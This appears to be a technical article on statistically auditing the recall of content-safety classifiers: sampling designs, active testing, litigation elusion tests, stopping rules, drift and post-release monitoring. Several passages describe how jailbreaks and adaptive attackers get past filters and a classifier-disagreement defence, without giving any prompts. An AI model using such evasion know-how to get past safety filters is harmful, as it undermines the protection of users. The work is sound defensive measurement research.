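In stratified sampling, the team divides the pool into strata, such as bands of classifier scores, and draws a random sample from each. To estimate the total number of misses, it multiplies the rate of misses in each sample by the size of the stratum and adds up the results. The team doesn't have to weight individual messages, and the estimate is right on average however the labels are split among the strata, as long as every stratum gets some.

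Neyman allocation is the standard way to divide them. It gives stratum $h$ a number of labels

$$m_h \propto N_h\,\sigma_h,$$

where $N_h$ is the size of the stratum and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the outcome within it. A stratum where every message has the same outcome needs hardly any labels, because one message represents all the others. For a yes-or-no outcome, $\sigma_h$ is $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, where $p_h$ is the share of messages in the stratum that the classifier missed.

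Suppose that 40 of the 50 misses are among the 20,000 unflagged messages with the highest scores, and the other 10 are among the remaining 970,000. The miss rate is then 0.2% in the first group and about 0.001% in the second. With 64,300 labels, Neyman allocation puts about 14,300 in the first group and 50,000 in the second, so a message in the first group is about 14 times as likely to get a label. The estimated number of misses has a standard error of about 14, compared with 27 for a simple random sample of the same size, which would need more than three times as many labels to match it.

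A team can't calculate this allocation in advance, because it depends on the miss rates that the audit is supposed to measure. Estimating those rates from a small pilot sample, the usual solution, works badly here. A pilot of 5,000 labels in the lower stratum has a 95% chance of finding no misses. If it finds none, the formula, applied literally, would give that stratum no more labels, although it holds 98% of the unflagged messages.

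Mussmann and colleagues faced the same problem in counting false alarms rather than missed cases. They counted errors separately among pairs of similar questions, where they expected most of the mistakes, and among pairs drawn at random from the rest. Mistakes were rare in the rest, but they included it because it was far larger.

### An audit of the unflagged messages

An estimate with a small standard error isn't yet a guarantee. Suppose the team wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the classifier's recall is at least 90%. Moderators have labelled all the flagged messages and found 950 harmful ones. Recall is at least 90% if the classifier missed no more than 105 others. It actually missed 50, so it should pass.

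First take a purely random audit of 64,300 of the 990,000 unflagged messages. Each message in the sample stands for 15.4 in the pool. When harm is this rare, the number of misses in the sample closely follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. The upper bound for $k$ misses is the expected count at which finding $k$ or fewer would have only a 5% chance:

| Misses found in the sample | 95% upper bound on the expected count | Upper bound on misses in the pool |
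|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 46 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 73 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 97 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 119 |

The classifier passes if the sample contains at most two misses. With 50 misses in the pool, the sample contains 3.25 on average, and the chance of two or fewer is

$$e^{-3.25}\left(1+3.25+\frac{3.25^2}{2}\right)\approx 0.37.$$

So a classifier with a recall of 95% fails this audit nearly two times in three, after people have read 64,300 messages.

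Now suppose the team spends the same number of labels differently. People label all of the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages and a random 44,300 of the other 970,000. The misses in the top group are now known exactly. Each message in the random part stands for 21.9 others, so finding none there means at most 65 misses among the rest, and finding one means at most 103. How often the classifier passes depends on where its misses are:

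| Design and location of the 50 misses | Most misses allowed outside the top group | Finds allowed in the random part | Expected finds | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64,300 labels at random | | 2 | 3.25 | 37% |
| Guided, 40 misses in the top group | 65 | 0 | 0.46 | 63% |
| Guided, misses spread evenly (1 in the top group) | 104 | 1 | 2.24 | 34% |
| Guided, 10 misses in the top group | 95 | 0 | 1.83 | 16% |

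Guided sampling does much better than random sampling when most of the misses score just under the threshold. When the scores don't indicate where the misses are, the 20,000 labels at the top are mostly wasted. In the last row, which covers the threats in a dialect, 40 of the misses score near zero, and guided sampling does much worse than random sampling.

The guarantee holds in all these cases. A classifier with recall below 90% has at most a 5% chance of passing, wherever its misses are, because the team still samples the low-scoring messages at random. Poor scores only make a good classifier more likely to fail. If the team used all 64,300 labels on the highest-scoring messages, it could not set an upper limit on the misses among the other 925,700.

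The comparison is slightly unfair to random sampling. Random samples of 58,900 and 64,300 both allow two misses, but the smaller one contains fewer on average, so the classifier passes more often with it, 43% of the time. Adding labels helps only when there are enough of them to allow another miss. A fairer comparison sets the classifier's chance of passing at just over 80% for both designs. The random audit then needs about 158,500 labels. The guided one needs about 90,000, or about 43% fewer, if 40 of the misses are in the top group.

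That is a useful saving, but 90,000 labels is still a lot, and the team saves labels only if it guesses correctly where the misses are. Most of the labels go to low-scoring messages, and no ranking by score can remove the need for these labels.

### Letting the sample adapt

Instead of guessing, the team can let the labels show which scores are worth sampling. Marchant and Rubinstein do this with adaptive importance sampling:

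1. The program sorts the pool into blocks of messages with similar scores (256 blocks in their experiments). It uses the scores to make a first guess at the share of harmful messages in each block.
2. It gives each message a chance of selection that depends on how much its label is likely to affect the estimate.
3. It draws a batch, people label it, and the program gives each label an importance weight.
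4. The program updates the share of harmful messages in each block. Neighbouring blocks inform each other, so a harmful message in one raises the estimate for the next one too.
5. It goes back to step 2 until the labels run out. Estimated recall is the total weight of the harmful messages that the classifier caught, divided by the total weight of all the harmful messages that people found.

For recall, a message's chance in step 2 is proportional to its estimated probability of being harmful, multiplied by $1-R$ if the classifier flagged it and by $R$ if it didn't, where $R$ is the current estimate of recall. When $R$ is 95%, an unflagged message gets 19 times the chance of a flagged one that looks equally likely to be harmful. This higher chance is useful because a miss changes the estimate far more than another catch does.

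Marchant and Rubinstein tested the method on seven pools with known labels, mostly for tasks such as matching product listings or detecting card fraud. In one pool, about one pair of listings in 1,000 was a true match, close to the base rate in the million-message pool. When estimating F1 on that pool, random sampling and a simple form of stratified sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the importance sampling methods. After 2,000 labels, the adaptive method was best or tied for best on six of the seven pools. Random sampling was competitive where the classes were closer in size.

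On the same product listings, they also used 5,000 labels to estimate how precision and recall change with the threshold. Their estimates stayed close to the true curve in all 100 runs they plotted, while those from random sampling varied too much to be used for choosing a threshold. This is good evidence that guided sampling can measure recall on a rare class. However, two listings for the same product usually look alike, so a classifier's scores probably rank missed matches much better than they would rank threats in an unfamiliar dialect.

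If the program initially rates low-scoring blocks as harmless, it rarely samples them and so rarely finds the misses that would correct that rating. Every message keeps some chance of being sampled, so the estimate does approach the true recall with enough labels. But the confidence intervals also rely on large samples, and an audit that has found two or three misses with very different weights has far too little data for them. Marchant and Rubinstein's method is therefore better suited to tracking recall with few labels than to proving that recall exceeds some level.

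### Active testing of language models

In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) gave this way of choosing test examples its name. They point out that research on active learning largely ignores the cost of test labels. A second model, called the surrogate, predicts where the model under test is likely to be wrong, and people label more examples there. Farquhar's weights then correct the estimate.

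*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation enough to make this practical for large models. The surrogate gets a few labelled examples in its prompt instead of being retrained, and it can be smaller than the model under test. With up to 400 labels on four text classification tasks, the method's error in estimating average performance was typically 25 to 50% lower than with random sampling. It did badly in one case because the dataset contained many wrong labels. An audit for rare misses would have the same weakness, since one harmless message wrongly labelled harmful can count as thousands of misses.

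Berrada and colleagues also worked out how to judge the accuracy of a single run. Their approximate 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time. That is fine for a rough check, but a safety guarantee with the same shortfall would be wrong 12% of the time instead of 5%.

Two papers from 2026 extend active testing to models that write answers instead of choosing a category. In *Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns each medical or science question into a statement for the tested model to judge true or false, which makes its uncertainty comparable between questions. The best selection rule had about 40% less estimation error than random sampling. But the most obvious rule, which favours the questions where the model is least certain, had nearly twice the error of random sampling, and more than four times the error on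 one of the three datasets. The paper attributes this to language models often being confident in wrong answers.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with the weights in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. When the surrogate is confident about a question that the tested model gets wrong, that question is unlikely to be selected but has a huge weight if it is. They found that such mismatches were common enough to make weighted estimates no better than those from random sampling, even with a better measure of uncertainty.

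They therefore switched to strata. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the program groups the questions by how much the answers differ in meaning. It then approximates Neyman allocation by

$$m_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}+0.75\right),$$

where $p_h$ is how consistently the surrogate answers the questions in stratum $h$. The square root is never above 0.5, so the stratum with the most labels for its size gets at most 1.67 times as many per question as the one with the fewest. This is only a gentle tilt away from random sampling, and it means that questions on which the surrogate is confident still get plenty of labels. At a budget of 70 labels, the mean squared error fell by up to 28%, and on average the method needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision.

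None of these experiments on language models measured recall on rare harms. Berrada and colleagues included a set of hate speech, but they estimated the model's average loss over all the examples. Liu and colleagues estimated average performance on exam-style questions and image tasks. An average like this is a very poor measure of how many harmful messages a safety classifier misses. In the million-message pool, the classifier makes 9,100 mistakes, of which 9,050 are false alarms, so a program that looks for mistakes of any kind would use nearly all its labels on false alarms.

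### Sampling the discarded pile in litigation

Lawyers have had to count misses for much longer. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions. The *TAR 1 Reference Model* (2024) describes technology-assisted review, in which experts judge a smaller set of documents and software extends their judgements to the rest. The other side then wants to know how many relevant documents remain among those nobody read.

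An elusion test samples the discarded documents to estimate elusion, the share of them that are relevant. In the million-message pool, elusion would be 50 in 990,000, or 0.005%. Courts sometimes require such a test. A 2023 order, reproduced on FindLaw, required the company Deal Genius to review a sample of the documents its searches had not picked out.

The United States District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), set out a fuller procedure. It required a random sample from each of three groups:

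- 500 documents that the review had found relevant
- 500 documents that human reviewers had marked as not relevant
- 2,000 documents that the software had excluded, so that nobody had read them

An expert labels all 3,000 documents without knowing which group each came from. The parties use each sample to estimate the number of relevant documents in its group, then divide the first group's estimate by the sum of all three to get recall. Under the order, a recall estimate of around 70 to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but isn't enough on its own to show that the review was adequate. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents contain anything new and important. A safety team could likewise label cases blind, and read the missed cases as well as count them.

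The sample sizes, though, suit collections where relevant documents are fairly common. If a team drew 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged messages, it would find no misses 90% of the time. It would then estimate a recall of 100%, but could say with 95% confidence only that recall is at least 39%. If it found one miss, it would estimate 495 misses and a recall of 66%, and it could never get an estimate between 66% and 100%.

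Lawyers' tools have had similar problems. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024) found that the elusion test recommended by one leading provider gave inconsistent and improbably high estimates of recall. Like accuracy, elusion can also look good when a classifier misses every rare case. In the million-message pool, a classifier that caught nothing would still have an elusion of only 0.1%.

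*TAR on Social Media* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) applied this kind of review to content moderation. The study used 115,737 Wikipedia comments and 61,232 exchanges from the social network ASKfm, all already labelled by people for various kinds of abuse. Each simulated review trained a classifier on up to about 8,000 labels, and people then read the remaining items in order of score until the review had found 80% of the abuse. Compared with training on random items, training on items the classifier was uncertain about cut the total number read by up to 55% on Wikipedia and 28% on ASKfm. On Wikipedia, the average fell from about 47,100 items to 21,100.

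Yang and colleagues knew when a review had reached 80% recall because they could look up every label. A real platform would have to estimate recall from a random sample. They did not count the labels for that sample because every method would need the same number. Leaving them out keeps the comparison between methods fair but overstates the share of all labels saved. The rarest kind of attack they tested on Wikipedia had a base rate of about 0.18%, so a random sample with even 14 cases would take about 7,800 labels. The rarest category on ASKfm made up 0.04% of the exchanges, or about two dozen cases in the entire collection.

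### Stopping when the sample looks good

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show that a team breaks the guarantee if it watches its estimate as labels come in and stops when the estimate reaches the target. Suppose reviewers want to find half of the relevant documents. They set aside a random sample of ten relevant ones, then work through the collection until they have come across five of the ten. Ten random points divide a line into 11 gaps that are equal on average, so the fifth point lies, on average, 5/11 of the way along. The reviewers will therefore have found about 45% of the relevant documents on average, not 50%. Sampling error moves the estimate above and below the true value, and reviewers who follow this rule are more likely to stop while the estimate is too high.

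A common practice in litigation has the same flaw in a worse form. Reviewers sample the discarded documents and stop if they find nothing relevant. If they do find something, they add the sample to the training data, continue the review and test again later. Suppose a classifier misses 106 harmful messages, just too many for 90% recall. A random sample of 28,000 unflagged messages has a 5% chance of containing none of them. If the team retrains and tests ten times with fresh samples, and the retraining doesn't help, there is a 40% chance that at least one sample will contain no harmful messages.

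The simplest repair is to plan for all ten tests and divide the 5% between them. Each one then needs about 49,500 labels instead of 28,000. Lewis and colleagues offer a cheaper repair for a review in which people read documents in order of score. The team first labels a random sample until it contains a set number of relevant documents. It also fixes in advance how many of these the review must come across before it stops. For 80% recall with 95% confidence, some of the combinations are:

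| Relevant documents in the random sample | Number the review must find before stopping |
|---|---|
| 14 | 14 |
| 30 | 28 |
| 158 | 135 |
| 457 | 380 |

With a sample of 30, a team that watched the estimate would stop after finding 24, which is 80% of the sample. Stopping at 28 is safe because, when the review has found just under 80% of all the relevant documents, the chance that it has already found 28 or more of the 30 is about 4%. The stopping point is fixed, so the team makes only one test, however often it looks at the count.

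The smallest sample rarely requires the least work, because reviewers may have to read nearly the whole collection to find the last of its 14 relevant documents. In one category of news articles, the most laborious of 100 simulated reviews with a sample of 14 took 14 times as much work as the most laborious with a sample of 30. But random sampling takes many labels when relevant documents are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, finding 30 takes about 30,000 labels.

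Some stopping rules avoid the random sample by extrapolating. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) fits a curve to how often reviewers find relevant documents as they go down the ranking, and uses it to predict how many are left. The method reached the desired recall in most cases without excessive reading. But a curve that falls smoothly towards zero can't predict a cluster of threats near the bottom of the ranking, so such a rule doesn't protect against confident misses.

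When training and testing share a limited supply of labels, every label used for training is one fewer for the test. *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* (Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues, 2013) proposes that developers train however they like, then commit to a final classifier, choose the size of the test, draw a new random sample and use it once. A classifier that comfortably exceeds the target needs a smaller test, so up to a point, further training can save at least as many test labels as it uses.

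They tried this with a budget of 10,000 labels and a target for F1. Developers stopped training as soon as they estimated that the remaining labels were enough for the test. They had planned for a 93% chance of passing, but only 79% of the classifiers that reached the test passed it. The same bias had affected the decision to stop training, which depended on noisy estimates of how good the classifier was. Here the bias wasted labels but did not weaken the guarantee, because the final test used new labels and was run only once.

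Some statistical tests also let a team check the results after every label. Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, build on one such method, called testing by betting. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the team hopes to disprove. The bets are set up so that the gambler can't expect to profit if the claim is true. In that case, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20, however long the betting continues. If the gambler does reach 20 dollars, the team can stop at once and reject the claim with 95% confidence.

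For the million-message pool, the test tries to disprove the claim that the classifier missed at least 106 harmful messages. People label messages, each drawn at random from all 990,000 that the classifier did not flag. A bet suited to a classifier that missed about 50 multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.0000566 for each harmless message and by 0.47 for each miss. If people find no misses, the wealth reaches 20 dollars after about 53,000 labels. Each miss they find adds about 13,300 labels to that total.

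With 50 misses in the pool, this takes about 161,000 labels on average, about as many as the fixed audit that passed the classifier just over 80% of the time. Unlike with the fixed audit, the team can keep labeling after an unlucky start instead of failing and starting over. The team also needs fewer labels if the classifier is better than expected. With only 10 misses, the same bets would take about 61,000 labels on average.

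## Whether the guarantee holds when inputs change

A measured recall applies only to the classifier, threshold, written policy, message source and time period used to measure it. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a deployed safety classifier relies on future inputs resembling the ones its developers calibrated it on. When the inputs stop resembling them, the developers find out only when somebody labels new messages. A company can also end a guarantee by, for example, rewriting the policy or retraining the model. How much new labeling it needs to replace the guarantee depends on which of the old labels are still valid.

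### When the mix of inputs drifts

Suppose a filter catches 99% of a common kind of harm and 50% of a rare kind. If the rare kind makes up a share $q$ of harmful messages, overall recall is

$$R = 0.99(1-q) + 0.50q = 0.99 - 0.49q.$$

When the rare kind makes up 1% of harmful messages, the filter's recall is 98.5%. If that share grows to 20%, recall falls to 89.2%, even though the filter hasn't changed. A test on 300 harmful messages before the change would have included about three of the rare kind, which is too few to show how badly the filter handles it.

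The old labels are still correct in this case. The recall for each kind also still holds, as long as the messages within each kind look the same as before. The team has to buy a new random sample to estimate the mix, and can then reweight its old results. If it measured each kind separately, it also knows in advance that no mix of these two kinds can push recall below 50%. It has no such floor for a kind of harm that it has never labelled. If the filter misses all of a new kind that makes up 20% of harms, recall falls from 98.5% to about 79%.

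*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a malware detector on three months of files and tested it on each later month. Families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught 70 to 96% of the malware from these new families, compared with 97 to 99% from known families. Its AUC never fell below 0.9986, so a team that tracked only AUC would not have noticed the lower detection rate on new families.

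The closest thing to field evidence for a chatbot filter is *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which collected 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and 19,650 harmless queries, all dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues reconstructed this history from public archives, partly by sampling jailbreaks in proportion to users' votes, so a detector's performance on live traffic could decline faster or slower.

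Piet and colleagues also retrained the detector every week on its own labels, with no new human labels. This cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Retraining worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones, and they warn that it fails on completely novel attacks.

### When the policy or the model changes

If a company widens its policy, the messages it has labelled harmful are still harmful, but any message it has labelled harmless might now break the rules. Narrowing the policy has the opposite effect. Widening requires more relabelling in an audit of recall, because nearly all the messages in a random sample are labelled harmless, and people have to reread every one that the new clause could affect.

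The classifier may also be worse at enforcing the new clause than the old ones. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, added a clause that a chatbot breaks the policy by agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers not trained on this clause had recall about 12 points lower on it than on the clauses they were trained to enforce.

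Retraining the classifier doesn't invalidate any labels, but the team has to measure recall again. It can reuse the old test set without labelling more examples, provided that nothing the team learned from that set influenced the new version.

A probe can stop working even if nobody retrains it, because its inputs are a chatbot's internal activations, which change when the company updates the chatbot. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such updates by adding noise to a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text. They report that a change of about 2% reduced a toxicity classifier's AUC from at least 0.85 to chance. The real change was probably much larger, because the paper's formula applies noise to each of roughly 900 numbers separately, which adds up to about 60% of the embedding's magnitude.

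The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, and 72% of its mistakes had a confidence above 0.8. A team that monitored confidence would probably have noticed the problem too late, so teams should rerun a labelled test whenever the underlying chatbot changes.

### When one test set guides repeated choices

A team that keeps choosing whichever version does best on a test set will gradually fit its classifier to the quirks of that set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated data on which no classifier could do better than 50%. After they repeatedly used the same test set to make choices, the accuracy measured on that set was over 63%.

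In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose changes to a program that predicts forest cover types. Over 200 rounds, they compared the candidates on the same 2,000 examples and kept the best one whenever it beat the current program. Nearly 20% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. Their own method gave the language model only the decision to accept or reject a change, and required stronger evidence as the run went on. It accepted no false improvements in 30 runs, and the final programs were about as good as those from the first method.

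This works because a yes or no reveals very little about the test set. Suppose a team tests ten successive versions of a filter and learns only whether each one passed. There is one possible first version, two possible second versions (one for each result of the first test), four possible third versions and so on, or 1,023 in all. The team can split its 5% chance of error equally between them. To show 99% recall without a miss, it then needs

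$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/1023)}{\ln 0.99} \approx 987.7,$$

or 988 harmful messages for all ten tests. Ten fresh test sets with the same overall confidence would need 528 each, or 5,280 in total.

The saving disappears if the developers look at which messages the filter missed. Reporting detailed scores also uses up a test set faster. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of criteria reported, which is a problem for teams that want a separate result for each category of harm.

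Reusing a test set has done less damage in practice than the theory allows. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that the best models on a heavily reused image benchmark also did well on newly collected images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes this partly to similarity among the models. Safety teams shouldn't rely on this, because that benchmark had 50,000 test images, while a measurement of recall may depend on a few hundred harmful messages. The first paper also found that, in the worst case, overfitting takes fewer tests when there are fewer classes, and a safety classifier usually has two.

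### When people adapt to the filter

A random sample shows how often the filter misses harm in ordinary use, but somebody trying to get past the filter can make repeated attempts. If it misses 0.1% of harmful messages, a person who sends 1,000 independent rewordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and a person who learns from each failure should need fewer. If other people then copy the version that worked, a growing share of harmful messages will be ones the filter almost never catches. Redwood Research's injury classifier had a recall of 99.9% on ordinary stories, yet contractors could find failures in under an hour.

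Cunningham and colleagues give a similar caution about their low-compute detectors for questions about biological weapons. The detectors did well on prompts from people who had attacked an earlier system, but those people didn't know about the new detectors or have access to them. Such probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model under attack. Cunningham and colleagues are also wary of placing a low-compute detector in front of a stronger one, because even a small weakness in the first could help an attacker a lot. They recommend testing the detectors against people who attack them directly before relying on the results.

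Leong's experiments show how much an attacker's knowledge of a defence can matter. One possible defence compares two classifiers' scores and flags inputs on which they disagree. With Llama Guard as the second classifier, this caught 37 of 49 inputs that had fooled the first. In another experiment, with two closely related classifiers, the attacker also took the comparison into account, and 11 of 20 inputs received low scores from both.

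When attackers adapt, labels from random audits remain valid for ordinary users, and labels on successful attacks also remain valid. Developers can use the attack labels for training and to check that later versions still block the same attacks. A failed attempt to break the filter goes out of date much sooner, because it is evidence about only one version of the filter and one group of attackers, with the time and tools they had. The company therefore has to pay for a new attempt after each major change.

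### A standing audit after release

A company has to keep labelling messages after release to notice any of these changes. One way is a standing random audit, in which people label a fixed number of randomly chosen messages every day. Suppose the million-message pool is one day's traffic. An audit of 1,000 unflagged messages a day would find one of the filter's 50 daily misses about once every 20 days. If recall fell from 95% to 80%, the filter would miss 200 messages a day, and the audit would find one about every five days.

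The table shows how long it takes to collect enough labels to notice a fall in recall, assuming the team counts misses over a fixed period and raises an alarm if the count reaches a set number. The alarm has at most a 5% chance of going off if nothing has changed, and about an 80% chance if recall has fallen by the amount shown.

| Recall falls from 95% to | Labels needed | Misses that trigger the alarm | At 100 labels a day | At 1,000 a day | At 10,000 a day |
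|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 168,000 | 14 | 4.6 years | 5.5 months | 17 days |
| 80% | 27,000 | 4 | 9 months | 27 days | 3 days |
| 50% | 5,900 | 2 | 2 months | 6 days | Under a day |

If the filter stopped catching the 40 threats in some dialect, overall recall would fall by at most four points, and the team would need about eight months to detect the drop by auditing 1,000 labels a day. The team should also compare the number of misses with the number of harmful messages the filter catches, because misses increase when harmful messages become more common, even if recall stays the same.

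The 5% applies to a single period, so a team that repeats the check for years will get false alarms. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) avoids this with a test that stays valid however often the team checks. The team calculates an upper limit on the error rate before release and, after each new label, a lower limit on the error rate since release. The alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance set in advance. The chance of ever getting a false alarm stays below a chosen level, even if the traffic keeps changing in harmless ways. When the traffic drifts, though, the test tracks the average error since release, so a sudden fall in recall after a good year would take longer to detect.

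Many teams would like to monitor the inputs because that takes no labels, but similar shifts in the inputs can have opposite effects on a model's error rate. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) shows this with a model that predicts income from census data. Compared with California, the inputs had shifted by similar amounts in Washington, DC and South Dakota, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

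A monitor can also miss a harmful change. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested several monitors on public comments from different periods. The one that tracked overall wording raised no alarm while identity attacks and missed toxic comments both became more common. The most direct monitor tracked missed toxic comments, but it relied on labels that were already in the dataset, and a live platform would have to buy them.

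Cao's method requests extra labels when the inputs shift, but raises an alarm based only on the labels. If people label every hundredth message, up to 99 messages can pass after a harmful change before one is labelled. Cao proves that no rule based only on earlier labels can avoid a delay of about this length in the worst case, but a rule that also uses the inputs sometimes can. However, a harmless shift can make the program request labels for nearly every message.

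Sandoval and Topcu tested a similar combination in 100 simulated cases in which a new kind of harm gradually entered the traffic. After a monitor that needs no labels raised the alarm, the program collected a median of 600 labels per case from a language model and used them to update a small correction layer on top of the classifier. In 79 cases, this brought recall and false alarms back to within five points of their earlier levels. However, in a separate test of the monitor, the new kind of harm made up a median of 11.5% of traffic by the time the alarm went off. That is more than 100 times the base rate of all harm in the million-message pool, so a monitor like this could easily miss a new kind of harm that is rare.

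### Calling an expert for unfamiliar inputs

A system can also send a person any message that is unlike those people have already labelled. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025; AISTATS 2026) gives a rule of this type with a guarantee. The program represents each message as a point in space. For each label, it forms the convex hull of the points an expert has given that label, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them. On a line, this is the stretch between the two outermost points. A new message inside a hull gets that hull's label, and one outside every hull goes to the expert, whose answer enlarges one of the hulls.

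If the true region for each label is also convex, every hull lies inside the right region, so the program never gives a wrong label. Its only cost is the expert's time. Réveillard and colleagues measure this as regret, the total cost compared with that of a program that knew every answer from the start. They assume that messages are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Under some further conditions, regret after $T$ messages then grows no faster than $\log^d T$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. On a line with $N$ labels, the expected number of expert calls is at most

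$$2N\ln(T+1),$$

which is about 55 for two labels and a million messages.

The number of expert calls depends on the input distribution staying fixed, but the accuracy of the labels doesn't. If users start writing about new things, the program still gives no wrong labels, but it calls the expert much more often. If an adversary chooses the messages, no algorithm can keep the cost from growing in proportion to $T$. Rewriting the policy is worse because it moves the true regions, which can make the existing hulls wrong.

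Convexity is a bigger problem for harmful content. Suppose a short stretch of threats lies between two groups of harmless messages. Once the expert has labelled one harmless message on each side, the hull of the harmless messages covers all the threats. The program then labels the threats harmless without calling the expert, which is the kind of confident miss that a safety team worries about.

Text embeddings also have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the number of labelled points needed to fill a useful part of that space grows exponentially with the dimension. The strict rule would therefore send almost everything to the expert. Réveillard and colleagues offer a looser rule, which labels a message if it is much closer to one hull than to any other. This rule had the lowest regret of the methods they compared on a set of Quora questions, but they prove no limit on its regret and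 did not test it on moderation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) uses distance in a related way. Its algorithm asks for help when an input is very different from those on which an expert has already approved the same action.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, train a second, much simpler model to predict whether a language model's content moderation answer is right, based on the probabilities of the possible answers and the language model's stated confidence. The language model can also answer that the evidence is insufficient, in which case a senior reviewer takes over, or that the policy does not settle the case, in which case the company should clarify its rules. Bachar and colleagues report a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than with existing measures of uncertainty.

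They set the threshold for sending a case to a person by weighing the cost of a review against the cost of an undetected mistake. In their experiments, a review cost about 64% as much as a mistake, an estimate based on lost customers. A safety team would probably choose a very different ratio. If missing a threat is as bad as paying for 1,000 reviews, people should see every message with more than a 0.1% chance of being a missed threat. The predicted chances would then have to be accurate to a fraction of a percent. To check that, the team would need to label a random sample of the messages it did not send to a person.
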